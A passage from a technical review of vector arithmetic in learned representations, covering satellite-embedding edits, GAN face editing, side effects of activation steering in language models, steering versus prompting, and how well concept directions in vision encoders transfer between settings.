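The collateral change is unsurprising, because principal components are chosen to capture the most variation, not to isolate a single property. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) compared AlphaEarth's components with 20 groups of concepts from published maps, such as water and cropland. They counted a component as aligned with a group if it distinguished at least one of the group's classes from other land moderately well. The median component aligned with nine of the 20 groups.

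The 64 numbers themselves are even less specific, with a median of 12 groups each. Rahman found that the number labelled A57 rises with rainfall (a correlation of 0.78), leaf area (0.76) and dew point (0.74), and falls with elevation (−0.70). In a small study of British landscapes, van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis (2026), in *NeurEO*, found a number that responds to water and distinguishes the northern edges of woods from the southern ones.

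### Good probes, weak edits

A single principal component may be only loosely related to rainfall, so the shifts could have failed because the directions were poor. To check this, Rahman and colleagues repeated the shifts with linear probes, which can combine all 64 numbers. They fitted the probes with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Some probes were fitted to the whole country, some to each of five regions and some to the 100 neighbours of each starting place.

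The global probes explained much of the variation in each property, from 84% for rainfall (an *R*² of 0.84) to 98% for elevation. The local probes for rainfall had a median *R*² of 0.93. But local and global probes for the same property pointed in very different directions. The absolute cosine between them was 0.14 for rainfall, 0.21 for temperature, 0.28 for a vegetation index and 0.36 for elevation.

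The probes were worse edit vectors than the principal components. A one-standard-deviation step along a probe direction moved the target property by 0.007 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.073 for the local components.

The edit succeeds when measured by the probe's prediction, though. Moving one standard deviation along a probe's weights raises its prediction by one standard deviation of its predictions. For a local rainfall probe with an *R*² of 0.93, that is √0.93, or about 0.96, of the standard deviation of rainfall among the neighbours. The probe would therefore predict much more rainfall at the edited point, but the search typically returned a place where the target property had barely changed.

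Rahman and colleagues think this happens because the embeddings lie on a curved surface on which each property's direction rotates from place to place, so a direction learned from 100 neighbours fails one step beyond them. But a step of one standard deviation is no longer than the neighbours' typical spread in that direction, so it shouldn't take the edit far outside the neighbourhood. Probe weights can also make poor edit vectors even in a flat space, because they cancel out correlated properties. The experiments didn't test the difference of means, which usually works better than probe weights for steering language models.

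### Steps too short to reach another place

The comparison between probes and principal components uses steps of different lengths, because the researchers measured σ, the neighbours' standard deviation, separately along each direction. The neighbours vary most along the leading components, whereas a probe may put much of its weight on directions in which they vary little. If σ is 0.10 along a component and 0.02 along a probe direction, a one-σ step is five times as long for the component.

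A short step may not reach another place at all. Suppose the step has length *s*, and another stored embedding is at distance *r* from the starting point, at an angle θ to the step. It is closer than the starting point to the edited vector only if

*r* < 2*s* cos θ.

With a step of 0.02, the search can return a different place only if its embedding is within 0.04 of the start when it lies in exactly the right direction, or within 0.02 when it lies 60 degrees off. If no stored embedding is close enough, the search returns the starting place, and both the target effect and the collateral change are zero. An average effect of 0.007 could therefore mean that the target changed slightly in every edit, or that it changed by 0.07 in one edit out of ten and the other nine returned the starting place.

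Rahman and colleagues don't say whether they excluded the starting embedding from the results. Excluding it might not have helped much, because the index contains most places several times, once for each year. The nearest remaining embedding could easily be the same place a year later, with the same elevation and only year-to-year differences in rainfall.

The figure of 0.073 for principal components is also hard to judge without knowing how much change was possible. Rainfall varies little over 25 to 50 km in most of the country. Suppose its standard deviation among the neighbours is a tenth of the national one. Moving one standard deviation along a component that has a correlation of 0.7 with rainfall should then change rainfall by about 0.07 national standard deviations. If the paper's scores are in national units, 0.073 might be close to the most that such a step could achieve. Dividing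 the effect by the variation among the neighbours would show whether it is.

### Rotation, noise or missing variation

The main evidence for rotation is that the cosines between local and global directions are low, but random directions also have low cosines. The paper gives two chance values for 64 dimensions, 0.125 and 0.10. Its formula for the average absolute cosine, √(2/(π × 64)), gives 0.10, while 0.125 is the root-mean-square cosine, 1/√64. The 0.14 for rainfall is a median, and the comparable figure for random directions is about 0.08. Local and global rainfall directions are therefore related, but only weakly.

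Noise could account for much of the disagreement. A local probe fits 64 weights to only 100 places, many of which have nearly identical rainfall because the rainfall data come from a 4 km grid. An ordinary regression with 64 weights explains about 65% of the variation in 100 values of pure noise when scored on those same values. The ridge penalty reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and Rahman and colleagues don't say whether they calculated the local *R*² on places left out of the fit. The weights can also be unstable even when *R*² is high, because very different weights can give almost the same predictions when the 64 numbers are correlated.

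A split-half control, which Rahman and colleagues do not report, would separate noise from rotation. It involves fitting two probes at the same place, each to a different half of the neighbours, and calculating the cosine *c* between them. If their errors are independent, each probe has a cosine of about √*c* with the direction they both estimate.

Even if the true rainfall direction were the same everywhere, noise could reduce a local probe's cosine with it to 0.14. This would happen if two independent estimates from the same place had a cosine of about 0.02, because √0.02 is about 0.14. For noise to explain the elevation result in the same way, the two estimates would need a cosine of about 0.13. If this control instead gave a cosine of 0.8, noise would reduce a probe's cosine with the true direction only to about 0.89, and most of the disagreement would need another explanation.

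Even probes without any noise could disagree in a flat space. Rahman and colleagues found that the embeddings in a typical neighbourhood vary in effectively about ten dimensions. Suppose one set of weights *w* read elevation perfectly across the whole country. A ridge probe puts almost no weight on directions in which its examples don't vary, so each local probe would recover only the part of *w* that lies in its own ten dimensions. If those dimensions have a random orientation among the 64, the expected cosine with *w* is about

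√(10/64) ≈ 0.40.

This figure is rough, because the variation tails off gradually instead of stopping at ten dimensions, but it is close to the 0.36 for elevation, the property whose direction seemed most stable. The 0.14 for rainfall is further from it and needs more explanation.

Rahman and colleagues also found that the leading local and global principal components had an average absolute cosine of only 0.17. At 84% of locations, the main directions of variation differed from those at an adjacent location by more than 60 degrees. But components depend on which properties vary most in the data, so they can differ even if every property has a constant offset. For example, an embedding might have two numbers, one for climate and one for terrain. If climate varies most across the country, the global component points along the first number. If terrain varies most within 50 km of a mountain,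 the local component there points along the second. The two components then have a cosine of zero, even though the same vector changes the climate everywhere.

The data fit this account at least partly. Terrain and soil dominated the variation in small neighbourhoods, while temperature and climate dominated in larger ones. Alignment with the global component also rose as the neighbourhoods grew, but only from 0.15 with 20 neighbours to 0.21 with 2,000.

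Rahman and colleagues offer a similar alternative themselves. The processes that shape the land vary from place to place, so a local probe may learn only which properties occur together in its own area. If so, the space need not be unusually curved, and local probes are the wrong tool for edits across a whole country. Rahman and colleagues argue that both explanations support the same practical advice to search existing embeddings instead of constructing new ones.

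If the direction for rainfall really rotates from place to place, no single vector can work everywhere, and editing would require a different vector for each place or a curved path. If the probes are instead noisy or reflect local correlations, a better estimate of a single vector might work.

Benson and colleagues found some independent signs of regional structure. They trained sparse autoencoders on AlphaEarth embeddings and picked out three features that responded mainly to woody vegetation. For one, 80% of the most active sites had a tropical rainforest climate, and for another, 91% had subarctic or continental climates. The third was most active in drier regions. "More trees" may therefore correspond to different directions on different continents. But Benson and colleagues caution that the features may separate regions rather than types of vegetation. When they divided forest sites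 at random into compact areas of the same size, the divisions matched climate and vegetation maps about as well as the features did.

### Searching without editing

Ordinary nearest-neighbour search did much better than arithmetic. Rahman and colleagues took 10,000 places and found the ten nearest embeddings to each. For every environmental variable, they divided the standard deviation among the ten neighbours by their mean, then averaged the results to get a retrieval coherence score. A low score means the retrieved places are physically alike. The average was 0.144 on the Great Plains, where the land is fairly uniform, and 0.218 in the Pacific Northwest, where rainfall and vegetation change steeply over short distances.

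The geometry of a neighbourhood partly predicted its coherence. A linear model with five geometric measures explained 32% of the variation in coherence between places. The best single predictor was the average distance to the retrieved embeddings, with a correlation of 0.48. A user can therefore get a rough warning of an unreliable search without looking at any environmental data.

However, coherent retrieval is much easier than editing. It requires only that similar embeddings belong to similar places, while a targeted shift also requires finding the direction in which one property changes. If the search covered all seven years, as the full index does, up to six of the ten neighbours could be the starting place in other years, which would guarantee a good score. Retrieval also doesn't change rainfall, so finding a wetter counterpart of a dry place would require searching for similar places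 and then filtering them by recorded rainfall, much as the real-place baseline does.

### What should stay fixed?

Suppose you want to shift the embedding of a dry place in Nevada to make it wetter. It is unclear whether the vegetation should stay sparse. Adding grass and shrubs changes a property other than rainfall, but a place that gets more rain every year would normally have more plants.

An edit that changes rainfall can hold every other property constant, which isolates the effect of rainfall. It can also let the other properties follow their natural correlation with rainfall, so that the result resembles a typical place with that much rain. If rainfall and leaf area have a correlation of 0.7, places with one standard deviation more rain have on average 0.7 standard deviations more leaf area.

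If low places tend to be wetter, a shift that adds rain by following this correlation also lowers the elevation. But someone who wants to know what more rain would do to this place in Nevada wants the plants to respond and the elevation to stay the same. That requires knowledge of causes, which correlations alone don't provide.

Here are the three versions with invented numbers, in standard deviations. The last column shows a shift that one might actually get.

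| Property | All else constant | Natural correlation | Only effects of rain | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Leaf area | 0 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Elevation | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

For each property, the error is the difference between the change that occurred and the change the editor intended, which isn't always zero. If the editor intended everything else to stay constant, the error is the average collateral change, 0.35. If the editor intended the other properties to follow their natural correlation with rain, the error is 0.25, entirely because elevation did not fall. If the editor intended only the effects of rain, the error is 0.05.

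The choice also determines which vector to use. A vector from matched pairs is meant to change only the chosen property, while the difference of means also changes whatever usually varies with it. In the street example, the difference of means darkened the sky, which is an error if the sky was supposed to stay the same but correct if the aim was a typical wet street.

With satellite embeddings, it may be impossible to change one property and hold everything else constant. A search can return only places that exist, and few real places have both heavy rain and desert vegetation. Some of the 26 variables also measure nearly the same thing, such as annual rainfall and rainfall in the wettest month, or the several measures of greenness. No realistic edit could change one of these without changing its near-duplicates.

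The embedding might not have a separate way to represent more rain with the same vegetation. Benson and colleagues note that the model produces the released embeddings from only optical, thermal and radar satellite images, although its training also involved climate data. It therefore has to infer rainfall from the land's appearance, including its plants. If a place received more rain but its satellite images stayed the same, its embedding would not change.

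Rahman and colleagues counted every change in a non-target property as a failure of precision. But vegetation naturally responds to rainfall, so some of the collateral change from their local directions may have been realistic. Comparing each change with the one expected from natural correlation would show how much of the collateral change was realistic.

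## Changes in properties that were meant to stay fixed

An image generator or language model, unlike a search over satellite embeddings, can produce new output for almost any vector, so an edit could in principle change only one property. In practice, other properties usually change too, for several separate reasons.

The examples used to compute the vector may mix two properties. If most of the wet streets are also dark, the difference of means includes darkness as well as wetness. Matched pairs reduce this problem, but they don't help if the model itself represents two properties in overlapping directions, which often happens when the properties occur together in its training data. *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality in language models, found that the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" were similar, probably because texts about anxiety also tend to describe poor attention or clumsiness.

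Editing one property can change another even when their directions are perpendicular, because the layers after the edit may turn a change in the first property into a change in the second. An edit can also move the embedding so far that the output gets worse in every respect. The best-known remedy addresses only overlap between directions, not these two problems.

### Age, gender and eyeglasses

Unintended changes are easy to see in generated faces. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) worked mainly with PGGAN, a generative adversarial network that turns 512 random numbers into a portrait. They generated 500,000 faces and used a classifier to score each one for age, gender, smile, pose and eyeglasses. For each property, they trained a linear probe to separate the highest-scoring faces from the lowest-scoring ones and used its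 weights as the edit vector.

Probe weights are often poor edit vectors, but this case is an exception. The 512 numbers are independent and have equal variance, so their covariance matrix is the identity, and the best linear probe points in the same direction as the difference of means.

Adding the age vector made faces older, but it also tended to make them male. The cosine between the age and maleness vectors was 0.49, and the correlation between the two properties among the generated faces was 0.42. The cosine and correlation were 0.38 and 0.35 for age and eyeglasses, and 0.52 and 0.47 for maleness and eyeglasses. The smile and pose vectors were nearly perpendicular to all the others.

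The similarity follows from a simple model. Suppose the score for property *i* is

*sᵢ* = λᵢ(*nᵢ* · *z*)

where *z* is the list of random numbers, *nᵢ* is the property's vector, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ is a positive constant. Because the entries of *z* are independent and have a variance of 1, the correlation between two scores is exactly *nᵢ* · *nⱼ*, the cosine between their vectors. Adding the age vector once raises the age score by one standard deviation and the maleness score by 0.49 of a standard deviation.

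The edit therefore follows the correlation between age and gender in the generator's output. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *InterFaceGAN*, the longer version of this work, that the generator's correlations closely matched those in the training photographs. The change in gender is an error if the aim is to show what a particular woman might look like at 70, but not if the aim is to produce a typical older face like those in the training set.

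### Subtracting the overlap

To change age without changing gender, one can subtract the part of the age vector that lies along the gender vector. If *n*₁ is the vector for age and *n*₂ is the one for gender, the new edit vector is

*n*₁ − (*n*₁ · *n*₂)*n*₂.

Subtracting an edit direction's projection onto the gender vector *n*₂ leaves a direction whose dot product with *n*₂ is zero, so in the simple model, moving along it doesn't change the gender score. To keep several properties fixed, one subtracts the projection onto the span of their vectors. Shen and colleagues show faces that grow older without becoming male, and others that gain glasses without changing in age or gender.

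The subtraction also removes some of the target effect. If the cosine between the two vectors is *c*, the new vector changes the target score by 1 − *c*² times as much as the old one. For age and gender this factor is 0.76, and a slightly longer step can make up the loss. For a cosine of 0.87 the factor would be 0.24, and for two properties with the same direction it would be zero. In the longer version of their work, Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limit but expect such cases to be rare in spaces with many dimensions.

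Projection failed for a different reason in StyleGAN, a later generator that converts its random numbers into a second vector and makes the face from that. In this second space, the directions for different properties were almost perpendicular, and long edits disturbed hair and face shape less. But making a face older sometimes added glasses. Projection couldn't prevent this because the age and glasses directions had almost no overlap to subtract.

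The edit in this case barely changes the vector's dot product with the eyeglasses probe, but the generator draws glasses anyway. The probe therefore predicts the generator's output poorly. Shen and colleagues suggest that linear classifiers may not find accurate boundaries in the second space, where the vectors have a more complicated distribution.

They also edited 2,000 faces and scored the results with the classifier. In PGGAN, making faces older barely changed the eyeglasses score, but adding eyeglasses raised the age score a lot. The simple model allows this difference in size because the constant λ can differ between properties. But in that model each effect is a positive constant times the same cosine, so both effects must have the same sign. In language models, the two effects often have different signs.

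### Steering 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how activation steering towards one behaviour changes others in language models. They write the edit as

*h*′ = *h* + α*n̄v*

where *h* is the activation at the chosen layer and *v* is the difference of means for a behaviour, scaled to length 1. The number *n̄* is the average length of the activations at that layer, and α is the steering strength. With α = 0.05, the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation. They added it at every position in the prompt and the response.

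Their 67 behaviours range from empathy and humour to asking clarifying questions, adding security checks to code and refusing risky requests. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters. For each behaviour, they computed a vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. In each Gemma model, 52 of the vectors reliably changed the intended behaviour, as did 47 in Qwen. They kept only those vectors and measured each one's effect on all 67 behaviours.

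A side effect can appear only if the prompt gives the model an occasion to show that behaviour. For example, a model might respond to "Book me a flight" with a clarifying question, and to an angry customer's message with empathy. Ong and colleagues used 96 such prompts. For each prompt and vector, they generated four responses at each of five strengths, within a range where the text didn't become garbled or repetitive. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, then scored every response for every behaviour, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

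To measure the cross-effect of one behaviour on another, a straight line is fitted for each prompt to the second behaviour's scores against α, the strength of steering towards the first. The cross-effect is the average slope of these lines over all prompts. Suppose the average empathy score is 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 as α rises from −0.04 to 0.04 in equal steps. The slope is 0.4/0.08 = 5. Multiplying it by the width of the range, 0.08, gives a total change of 0.4 points, which can be compared between vectors with different ranges of α.

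Using a slope largely cancels out general damage to the output, because the slope is zero when steering by +α and by −α lower a score by the same amount. This leaves change that depends on the direction of the edit, but it also misses real side effects that are the same for both signs.

In 33 to 50% of the tested pairs, steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on the other, which amounts to about 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest effect in Gemma-3-4B was over a full point and occurred when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model take more initiative. Steering that model towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering it towards detecting harmful intent changed nine.

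Several checks suggest these effects are real. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, although this control was small. The cross-effects ranked similarly in separate halves of the prompts, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first on a sample of responses.

Human agreement with the judge is less certain. One researcher rated responses for 15 behaviours by correcting a language model's drafts, without seeing the judge's scores. The ratings reached the planned level of agreement with the judge on only four behaviours.

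### One pattern behind many side effects

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the cross-effects in all three models. It ranges from taking more initiative, giving more examples and explaining background to giving short, punchy answers. Many different edits therefore have much the same side effect of making the model more or less elaborate.

Most of the collateral change doesn't seem to come from natural correlations between properties, such as elaborate answers scoring high on many behaviours at once. In responses without steering, the strongest pattern explained only 9 to 10% of the variance in scores, and it had little in common with the pattern under steering. This differs from the generated faces, where maleness followed age because the two were correlated. Response length doesn't explain the collateral change well either, since a model based on length alone accounted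 for at most 19% of the variation in cross-effects.

Someone steering a model could watch for this pattern but would still miss some effects, because about half of the significant cross-effects were mostly independent of it. In the Gemma models, this was especially true of effects on safety behaviours such as refusal.

### Why cosines predict side effects badly

Ong and colleagues found no support for using cosine similarity to check whether adding a vector will change a property meant to stay fixed, such as refusal of harmful requests. A cosine near zero between the added vector and the property's vector is supposed to mean that the edit is safe. Across the vectors they tested, the correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal vector and its measured effect on refusal was slightly negative in every model, between −0.22 and −0.11.

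They also argue more generally that no symmetric measure can predict the sign of every effect. The cosine of *a* and *b* is the same as the cosine of *b* and *a*, so it makes one prediction for both directions of influence. But among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Random halves of the prompts reproduced both signs at least 95% of the time, so these pairs were not just noise.

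The cosine explained at most 19% of the variance in cross-effects on behaviours left out of the fit. The best of several variants, which corrected for factors such as uneven variation in the activations, reached 23%. The asymmetry of the cross-effects is only part of the reason the cosine explained so little. Their symmetric part makes up roughly 60 to 65% of their total squared size, so a better symmetric measure could in principle explain far more.

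The layers after the edit can produce both problems. Suppose that steering towards *A* adds (1, 0) to an activation and steering towards *B* adds (0, 1), so the cosine between the two vectors is zero. Suppose also that the later layers turn (1, 0) into (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.5, 1), and that the first number of the result determines behaviour *A* and the second determines behaviour *B*. Steering towards *A* then raises *B* by 0.5, and steering towards *B* lowers *A* by 0.5.

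### Forecasting the effects before steering

The example also suggests a better way to predict side effects: estimate what the later layers do to the vector and then read the other behaviour from the result. For each behaviour *j*, Ong and colleagues trained a linear probe *rⱼ* on activations four or five layers after the edit. They also fitted a matrix *W* that predicts those later activations from the activations at the layer of the edit. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour *i* on behaviour *j* is

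*rⱼ* · *Wvᵢ*.

The forecast uses an edit vector for the behaviour to be changed and a probe for the behaviour to be read. Exchanging the two behaviours, *i* and *j*, gives a different number, so the forecast can be asymmetric. It requires no steering. The researchers trained the probes and the matrix on fewer than 2,100 ordinary responses per model, whereas measuring all the cross-effects took about 128,000 steered responses.

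The forecasts were tested on behaviours whose cross-effects had not been used to choose the method's settings, and only where the probes could reliably detect the affected behaviour. Among the 10% of side effects that the method predicted would be largest, it got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common sign was right 50 to 58% of the time.

The new method predicted signs only slightly more accurately than the plain cosine, which got 66 to 75% right on its own top tenth of predictions. The difference wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero in any model. The new method was clearly better at ranking side effects. For a newly steered behaviour, its ranking had an average correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine.

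Some behaviours are easy to disturb whatever one steers, so neither method is the best guide to how large an effect will be. A behaviour's average response to other vectors identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did, but calculating that average requires first measuring the effects of many other vectors, so it doesn't help with a new model. The forecast is therefore most useful for deciding which behaviours to test before relying on an edit.

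### Projection in language models

If cosines predict side effects poorly, making them zero can't fully prevent those effects. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found cosines of up to 0.68 between the vectors for the five major personality traits, with the highest between extraversion and openness. Removing the overlap by projection made steering much less effective. Part of this loss may be geometric, because removing an overlap of 0.68 with just one other vector reduces the target effect by 46% if the step isn't lengthened. The study suggests that the projected vectors also pushed activations away from the model's normal range.

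Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, give the example of a psychotherapy chatbot, which should be warm without agreeing with everything the patient says. In Llama 2, steering against sycophancy lowered the share of sycophantic choices on a two-option test from 85% to 46%, but it also lowered the share of warm choices from 61.5% to 26.5%.

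Adding a warmth vector as well brought warmth up to only 30%. Ogasawara and colleagues then tried a different method, which measures how much of each steering vector an activation contains and sets those amounts to chosen values. This raised warmth to 43% with no further increase in sycophancy, but the model was still less warm than before steering. They think some of the remaining loss is inherent in the two traits.

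### When the step is too large

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define collateral damage as the average squared change along the directions of other features. If an edit moves the activation by δ, and *f* is the direction of another feature, the damage is

E[(*f* · δ)²] = δᵀΣδ, where Σ = E[*ff*ᵀ]

and E is the average over those features.

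The damage a step does to other features depends on its direction as well as its length. Suppose half of those features point along (1, 0) and half along (0.8, 0.6), and damage is the average squared dot product of the step with each feature's direction. A step of (1, 0) then causes damage of (1 + 0.64)/2 = 0.82, while an equally long step of (0, 1) causes only (0 + 0.36)/2 = 0.18. Most steering methods treat steps of the same length as equally damaging.

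This measure squares the changes, so doubling a step quadruples it. The changes only double, and so does the target effect if the model responds linearly. Side effects should therefore stay in proportion to the target effect as steering gets stronger, but in real models they do so only up to a certain strength.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles, deception and impersonations of public figures. As the strength increased, the responses became steadily less coherent and less relevant to the question. The intended trait peaked at a low to moderate strength and then faded, probably because the largest steps produced activations unlike any that the later layers had processed in training.

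Face generators have a similar limit. Shen and colleagues found that faces stopped looking like the same person once the edit went more than about five units past the boundary between having a property and lacking it. Fewer than one in a million random starting points are that far from the boundary, so the generator was trained on almost no such inputs.

On average, the steered responses in Bas and Novak's study scored 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with 79 and 82 for two models that received a prompt describing the behaviour. For coherence, the steered responses scored 49 and the prompted ones about 88. The steering averages may include strengths well past the peak, in which case they overstate how much a carefully chosen step would lower the scores. GPT-4.1 gave all the scores, and the researchers warn that it may give higher ones to exaggerated portrayals of a trait.

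The results also varied by type of behaviour. For personality traits, steering slightly outperformed prompting the same model, with a trait score of 91 against 88. For impersonating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored only 51, against 89 for prompting. Bas and Novak argue that a vector can shift the model's manner but can't supply the biographical knowledge that impersonation requires.

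Across the 50 behaviours, how far apart a vector placed the positive and negative examples had a correlation of only −0.045 with the strength of the trait in the steered responses, so this separation is of little use for identifying good vectors in advance. Collecting more examples was more useful, at least in the illustrated case of a vegan persona, where vectors from larger datasets tolerated stronger steering before quality collapsed.

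### Steering compared with prompting

Any method can have few side effects if it hardly changes the target property, so a fair comparison has to consider both the side effects and the size of the intended change. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built the SteerScope evaluation suite to do this in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts for most tests. Nineteen of the methods edit activations, two use prompting, and two fine-tune the model's weights.

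GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each response expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. SteerScope used eleven measures of side effects, including fluency, relevance, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and the refusal of harmless requests. The overall side-effect score is the average deterioration from the unsteered model, after dividing each measure by its range. A score of 0.10 means the measures got worse by an average of 10% of their ranges.

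Some activation methods made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did, but all of these had worse side-effect scores. The most effective of them in the smaller model was A-PSR, which learns to imitate the effect of a prompt and adjusts its strength for each word or word fragment. These are the changes in the smaller model's scores, on the scale from 0 to 2, in a test with 50 concepts.

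| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Adding the difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Adding the difference of means had about a third of the effect of prompting and did more damage. Methods that train the edit on the model's output generally did better than vectors computed directly from activations, probably because training can penalise edits that ruin the response, while subtracting two averages ignores what the later layers will do.

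Weak steering sometimes improved a model's performance on unrelated tests. For some methods, reversing the vector removed the gain in general knowledge or turned it into a loss, so the gain depended on the vector's direction and wasn't a general benefit of small disturbances. Such gains offset losses in SteerScope's average, so a method could change many properties substantially and still score close to zero.

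The steered models in all three large comparisons are small by current standards, with no more than 12 billion parameters. The judge is also imperfect. In an earlier test of the same judging method, its ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.58, about as well as people's ratings correlated with one another (0.57).

The result could also depend on giving all eleven measures equal weight, so Yang and colleagues recalculated the scores with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of these sets, no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, that share dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. Someone who needs to protect only one or two properties may therefore find a method that does better than prompting.

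## Whether a direction found in one setting works in another

The fourth premise of the argument for editing is that the same offset works at every starting point. If you estimate a wetness vector from pictures of streets, you may want to use it on other pictures of streets, on a different kind of input such as pictures of fields, or on the same kind of input in a changed context. For a language model, a changed context could be a new prompt or a later point in a conversation. A vector can work in one of these three cases and fail in another.

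A direction's success on similar examples is weak evidence that it will work in other settings. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, point out that any continuous function is roughly linear within a small enough neighbourhood. A model could therefore have a clear wetness direction for streets and an unrelated one for fields.

### From two to three in dots, fingers, digits and spheres

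Sonthalia and colleagues looked for this pattern in 46 vision encoders, networks that turn images into embeddings. They tested ten changes, including from two to three, from dry to wet and from young to old, each in several settings. They tested the change from two to three in pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and computer-generated spheres, and the change from young to old in pictures of faces and hands.

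They paired images within each setting by the smallest total distance between embeddings. Their direction consistency score for a setting *S* is

DC(*S*) = average over *k* of cos(Δₖ, *v*₋ₖ)

where Δₖ is the offset of pair *k* and *v*₋ₖ is the average offset of all the other pairs in that setting. To test transfer to another setting *S*′, they compared the offsets Δ′ₜ found there with *v*, the average offset from *S*:

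DC(*S*, *S*′) = average over *t* of cos(Δ′ₜ, *v*).

The baseline replaces the pairs under test with random pairs of images from all the settings together. With *m* settings there are *m*(*m* − 1) ways to carry a direction from one to another. The fragmentation score is the share of these in which DC(*S*, *S*′) is not significantly above the baseline. It is 0 if every direction transfers detectably and 1 if none does.

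A consistent direction appeared in 99.1% of the tests within a single setting but in only 52.2% of those across settings, where the share depended heavily on the property.

| Change | Consistent within a setting | Consistent across settings |
|---|---|---|
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Ancient to modern | 100% | 81.7% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
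| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |

Sonthalia and colleagues use the term "fragmented linearity" when a property's direction is consistent within each setting but differs between settings. They suggest that age and animal species transfer well because the visual cues stay the same. Wrinkles appear on both faces and hands, and a horse has the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, but three fingers and a handwritten 3 share no visual cue.

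The percentages are not strictly comparable between properties. There were 100 images of each number in each setting, but only 30 for each state in properties such as wetness. The significance threshold was 0.05/*m*², so the test was stricter for properties tested in more settings. Some of the dry-to-wet failures may be cases where the directions agreed but the test was too weak to detect it.

### What separation alone can produce

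The near-perfect results within settings are less impressive than they look. Imagine that the averages for "two" and "three" are a distance *d* apart, and that images typically lie a distance *s* from their own average in unrelated directions. If you paired the images at random, the cosine between an offset and the average offset would be about

*d* / √(*d*² + 2*s*²).

When *d* equals *s*, this is 0.58. In one supervised model, which was trained to assign labels to images, the scores for two to three within a setting were between 0.45 and 0.59. As with countries and their capitals, separation between the two groups alone could produce such scores.

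Choosing the closest pairs tends to raise the score further. It raises the typical cosine because it shortens the offsets without changing their total component along the average offset. The baseline uses unmatched pairs from all the settings and removes neither effect. A fairer control would shuffle the pairs within each setting, as Fournier and colleagues did for word analogies, but Sonthalia and colleagues don't report one.

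This objection applies less to the results across settings. Two groups can be far apart among both the dots and the fingers even if the two gaps point in different directions. DC(*S*, *S*′) is high only if the gaps point in a similar direction, which is what an editor needs to know before using a vector from one setting in another. The score can still mislead if, for example, the dirty rooms and dirty carpets in a collection both happen to be dark, because the shared direction may then reflect darkness rather than dirt.

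### Detectable transfer can still be weak

The supervised model had a fragmentation score of 0.67 for the change from two to three, because eight of the 12 transfers were no better than chance. Its score for the change from clean to dirty was 0.92. A CLIP model scored 0 for the first change and 0.08 for the second. A score of 0 means only that the agreement was statistically detectable in every case.

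The published scores also reveal how large the agreement was. If the offsets within a setting have similar lengths, then

DC(*S*, *S*′) ≈ DC(*S*′) × cos(*v*, *v*′)

where *v* and *v*′ are the average offsets of the two settings. Dividing the score across settings by the score within the target setting therefore gives the cosine between the two directions. One can calculate it from either direction of transfer, and for the models below the two results agree to within about 0.02. The table gives their averages for two to three.

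| Settings | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots and spheres | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Dots and fingers | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Fingers and spheres | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Fingers and digits | not detectable | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Spheres and digits | not detectable | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Dots and digits | not detectable | 0.26 | 0.26 |

In the supervised model, the same calculation never gives more than about 0.11. SigLIP's directions for dots and spheres are similar enough that a vector found with one might be useful for the other. But in CLIP, which has no fragmentation by the official score, the directions for dots and fingers have a cosine of only 0.15. Adding the dots vector to the embedding of two fingers would move it only 15% of the step's length along the direction that usually leads to three fingers.

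Unlike the other two models, DINOv3 was trained without captions. It connects the three settings that contain countable things but does not connect them to the written digits. Captions may explain the difference, since the word "three" can accompany a numeral as well as three objects. This is a plausible guess, but it rests on one model of each kind, and the models also differ in other ways.

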